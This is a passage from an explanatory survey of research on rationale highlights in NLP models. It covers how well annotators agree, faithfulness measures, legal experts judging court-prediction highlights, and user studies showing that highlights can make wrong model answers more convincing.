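|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.85 | 0.87 | 24 |
| e-SNLI | 0.74 | 0.80 | 9,807 |
| MultiRC | 0.73 | 0.75 | 99 |
| Film reviews | 0.71 | 0.80 | 96 |
| CoS-E | 0.62 | 0.65 | 100 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on Wikipedia) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 199 |

DeYoung and colleagues call this agreement substantial or better. The figures for e-SNLI, BoolQ and the film reviews are inflated, though, because each annotator is compared with a majority vote that includes their own. Even with this advantage, a model that imitated one e-SNLI annotator perfectly would score only about 0.8 against the majority. Fayyaz and colleagues tested word lists from GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.525 on e-SNLI, so the lists were further from the human highlights than people usually are from each other.

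### Human highlights in faithfulness tests

High agreement would be evidence of faithfulness if models relied on the words that people mark. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested whether they do by running the usual deletion tests on human highlights, with six datasets and four kinds of model. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT and the most accurate of the four, human highlights had a comprehensiveness of only about 0.3 to 0.5. Their sufficiency, which the paper defines as 1 minus the drop in probability, so that higher is better, was lower in RoBERTa than in logistic regression or random forests, two simpler classifiers, on five of the six datasets.

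Some low sufficiency scores came from annotation errors and others from model errors. One annotator highlighted evidence for the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997 but left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In another example, the words "sits" and "laying" justify the label "contradiction" because a man who is sitting on a couch isn't lying on it, but the model hadn't learned this, and sufficiency was 0.002.

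Some labels also have no evidence to highlight. In a dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia, annotators had nothing to mark in a polite comment. An empty highlight for one such comment had a sufficiency of 0.971, because the model predicts "no attack" even when it receives no text. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale both measures. If S is the sufficiency of a highlight, C its comprehensiveness, and S₀ the sufficiency of an empty highlight, then

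normalised sufficiency = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

normalised comprehensiveness = C / (1 − S₀)

with results outside the range from 0 to 1 cut off at its ends. In the beer example, the probability was 0.90 for the full review, 0.80 for the colour phrase alone and 0.35 without it. If an empty review gets 0.30, then S₀ is 0.40, normalised sufficiency is 0.50/0.60 = 0.83, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.55/0.60 = 0.92.

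Carton and colleagues also deleted random words from the human highlights. On film reviews, the highlights stayed sufficient even after many deletions, because they contained several reasons for the same verdict. On MultiRC, where an answer depends on several sentences together, sufficiency fell quickly. A highlight with an F1 score of 0.6 may therefore be adequate for a film review but lack something essential on MultiRC.

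### Legal experts and court decisions

Comparing words can't show whether a highlight would convince someone who knows the subject. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked legal experts to judge highlights for a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They first had to build a new dataset, because earlier ones labelled many cases as non-violations when the Court had never ruled on their merits or when a keyword search had missed the violation it found. In the training part of one earlier dataset, only 652 of the 3,549 cases labelled as non-violations were correct.

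Their classifier was LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text, which reached an F1 score of 0.77 on a balanced set of cases. The two main methods they compared were MaRC, the mask optimisation method by Brinner and Zarrieß, and ISR, which is based on Chrysostomou and Aletras's procedure for choosing the attribution method and highlight length separately for each text. They changed ISR to return several connected passages of at least five tokens each. The table also includes some of the simpler methods that ISR chooses from. The last two columns give the classifier's F1 score when it reads only the highlights (higher is better) and when it reads everything else (lower is better).

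| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1, highlights only | F1, highlights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Namazov and colleagues describe the faithfulness scores as strong, which is true of MaRC, but its training objective closely resembles the first two measures. ISR's sufficiency is barely better than random. When the researchers removed equal shares of the text and retrained the classifier, plain attention did best and ISR beat MaRC, so which method appears more faithful depends on the test.

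One expert marked the important facts in ten cases, knowing which article was at issue and that the Court had found a violation. A second expert, who didn't know the cases, then read only the highlighted text from each source. This expert judged whether the highlights supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred. ISR's highlights met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's met neither in seven.

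Many of the highlights were unreadable. For *Malayevy v. Russia*, ISR returned 25 fragments, such as "the city . 6 . on an" and "agreement . 7 . on". Most contain a full stop, often next to a paragraph number, which suggests that punctuation or layout scored higher than the facts of the case. The human expert chose fewer and longer passages, often whole paragraphs. Total length alone doesn't explain the difference, because the human highlights contained 3,959 tokens in total and MaRC's contained 5,183.

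The verdicts come from one person and cover ten cases, all of them violations. The test was also harsh, since a fragment that means nothing alone may be clear when it is highlighted within the full document. In an earlier round, experts judged single highlights from five cases and could consult the context, but they found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 highlights and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. Neither result shows whether the methods misrepresented the classifier, which would be a reason to replace them, or correctly revealed that it relies on legally irrelevant text, which would be a reason not to use the classifier.

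Expert judgements cost Namazov and colleagues thousands of euros, so they tested whether language models could replace the second expert. Without examples, Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the expert on sufficiency with a κ of 0.40, Mixtral with 0.22 and Gemma 2 27B with −0.03, which is no better than chance. With only 30 sets of highlights, the 95% confidence interval for Llama runs from 0.05 to 0.71. Showing the models some of the expert's other judgements helped Gemma but not Llama. In one version of that test, Mixtral and Gemma agreed with each other at 0.87 but with the expert at only about 0.2, so agreement among automated judges is poor evidence that they are right. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones might do better.

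### Checking a language model's answers

Highlights in a language model's answer have the more practical purpose of helping the reader check it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with tagged answers from their HoT prompts. They chose 30 correct and 30 incorrect answers from each of two datasets, one of arithmetic problems and one of reading-comprehension questions. They showed the tags as coloured highlights and made a second version of each answer without them. Since the wording was identical, any difference in the results should come from the highlights.

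The researchers randomly assigned 63 undergraduate and graduate students to see answers either with or without highlights. Each student judged ten answers as correct or incorrect, with at most two minutes per answer and no scratch paper or outside help.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |
| Accuracy on correct answers | 84.48% | 78.82% |
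| Accuracy on incorrect answers | 54.83% | 72.21% |

Highlights saved students about a quarter of their time but made wrong answers more convincing. Students accepted 45% of them with highlights and 28% without. In one example, a festival costs 420, the organiser has 90, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model tagged the facts correctly but did not subtract the club's share, so it answered 330 instead of 246. Highlights help a reader check that the numbers match the question, but not notice a missing step.

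The evidence that highlights reduce accuracy on wrong answers is stronger than the evidence that they improve it on correct ones. The standard deviations were between 20 and 30 points. If they describe differences between students and the two groups were about the same size, the 17-point loss is roughly 2.6 standard errors and the 6-point gain is less than one. Time-outs could account for part of both differences. The researchers counted a time-out as a judgement of "incorrect", which raises accuracy on wrong answers and lowers it on correct ones, and students without highlights were slower and probably timed out more often.

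Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still help overall, because models are usually right. If a model is right with probability M, a reader's expected accuracy is

with highlights: 84.48M + 54.83(1 − M)

without highlights: 78.82M + 72.21(1 − M)

Readers judge more answers correctly with highlights than without them when the model's accuracy, M, is above about 0.75. For a model that is right 90% of the time, readers judge 81.5% of the answers correctly with highlights and 78.2% without. But someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%. The purpose of checking is to catch errors, and out of ten wrong answers, a reader would miss about 4.5 with highlights and 2.8 without them.

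### Deciding with a model's help

Earlier experiments with classifiers found a similar effect. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants without help were right 51.1% of the time, while the classifier was right 87% of the time. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

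Highlighting the classifier's ten most important words, without revealing its prediction, improved people's accuracy slightly, though this gain may have depended on the three practice reviews. One participant noticed many highlighted uses of "my" in a fake practice review and looked for the same pattern afterwards. Showing only the prediction raised accuracy to 61.9%, and adding highlights raised it to 72.5%. Showing the prediction without highlights, but telling people that the classifier was about 87% accurate, had a similar effect, raising accuracy to 74.6%.

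The highlights seem to have worked largely by making people more likely to follow the classifier. Participants agreed with it in 78.7% of cases when they saw real highlights and in 73.4% when the highlighted words were random. Both rates were significantly higher than when participants saw only the prediction. The difference between real and random highlights was also significant, so the real ones did have some added effect. But when people are guessing and the classifier is usually right, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy. No group was as accurate as the classifier alone.

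In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed the same limitation in earlier studies and designed an experiment in which people couldn't improve their accuracy just by following the model. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks, two of which used highlights. In those two, participants decided whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with help from a classifier that was right 84% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The highlights were generated with LIME. Every group that received help also saw the classifier's confidence.

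People classifying beer reviews were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the classifier's prediction and confidence, and 88% when the words supporting the prediction were also highlighted. People and the classifier did better together than either did alone, but the highlights didn't measurably improve accuracy. They didn't help significantly on the book reviews either. Highlights that one of the researchers chose by hand did no better than LIME's, so the quality of the automatic highlights wasn't the main problem.

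On beer reviews, highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference that doesn't show in the averages. On book reviews, however, people who saw highlights corrected the classifier's mistakes somewhat more often. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were obvious to most readers, who then learned to rely on the classifier less. On beer reviews, 70% of people called the help useful when it included hand-picked highlights that adapted to the classifier's confidence, compared with 57% when it showed only the confidence, but the highlights didn't make them more accurate.

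### What readers take a highlight to mean

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that highlights mislead because readers assume a purpose behind them. People explain behaviour partly by its causes and partly by the intentions behind it, even for things that have no intentions. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, for example, participants attributed human emotions and motives to animated shapes. Readers may likewise take a highlight as a summary that the model made before deciding, or as evidence that it gathered afterwards to support its decision.

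A select-then-predict model's highlight isn't guaranteed to be a neutral summary, because the selector may already have determined the answer. Nor is it guaranteed to be evidence for an earlier decision, because the predictor nominally makes the decision after the words are selected. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether such highlights contain information that no reader would look for. Using only the positions of the selected words, a separate network predicted the outcome for IMDB film reviews with 69% accuracy for Lei and colleagues' model and 54% for FRESH, compared with 50% for guessing. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used the positions. Praise and criticism may simply tend to appear in different parts of a review.

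Jacovi and Goldberg object on ethical grounds to making highlights more plausible. A model trained for plausibility learns to justify its decisions rather than help readers understand them. When a decision is wrong, a plausible highlight makes the mistake harder to notice. The students who accepted nearly half of the wrong highlighted answers illustrate this danger, even though nobody had trained those highlights to persuade.

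Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy is to have the model decide from the full text first, then pick a highlight and check it. The highlight is then evidence chosen to support a decision already made, and accuracy doesn't suffer because the decision uses the full text. But many highlights may pass the check, so the two add that a useful one should explain why the model chose this class over a particular alternative. "He was thirsty" explains why someone drank water instead of nothing, but not why they chose water over tea. Similarly, the words that separate five stars from one may not separate five from four.

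The remedy makes one interpretation of the highlight correct, but readers still have to interpret it that way. Someone who mistakes verified evidence for the model's complete reasoning will still be misled, since the model may have relied on "delicious" and passed the check with the colour phrase. The remedy also doesn't help much when the model's decision is wrong, because it then provides sound evidence for the wrong class. The highlights in Bansal and colleagues' main condition were much like this. They were chosen after the prediction to support it, and on beer reviews they made people more likely to accept mistakes.

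Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both classes. When the classifier's confidence was low, people who saw both sets of highlights followed its prediction less often than people who saw only the evidence for that prediction. But their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, because doubting a prediction helps only if the reader can then find the right answer.
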